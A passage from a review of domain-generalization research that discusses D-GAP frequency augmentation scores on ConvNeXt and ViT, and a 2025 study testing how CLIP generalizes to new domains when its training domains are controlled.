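Wang and colleagues also tried two newer networks, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. D-GAP scored highest with both on PACS, OfficeHome and a set of digit datasets. On PACS with the transformer, it reached 86.4%, compared with 85.4% for SAM, which mixes amplitude and phase, and 79.0% for the better of two methods that don't alter frequencies. These results are encouraging for frequency mixing in transformers, but the table has no score for ordinary training, so the gain over it is unknown. With D-GAP, the transformer also scored lower on OfficeHome than a small ResNet (66.0% compared with 70.2%), which suggests that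 the transformer's training wasn't ideal.

Sketches, paintings and clip art may not be unseen domains for vision-language models such as CLIP, because their training images may already include them. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) controls for this by training CLIP models on chosen subsets of domains and classes. Training on more varied domains improved generalization, but the models still did worse on a new domain than a model that had seen similar images. Adding images of some classes in a domain didn't always help the models recognize other classes in that domain. An augmentation that makes familiar classes look unfamiliar might therefore help, but these experiments added real images in other styles, with outlines and brushwork that amplitude mixing can't supply.
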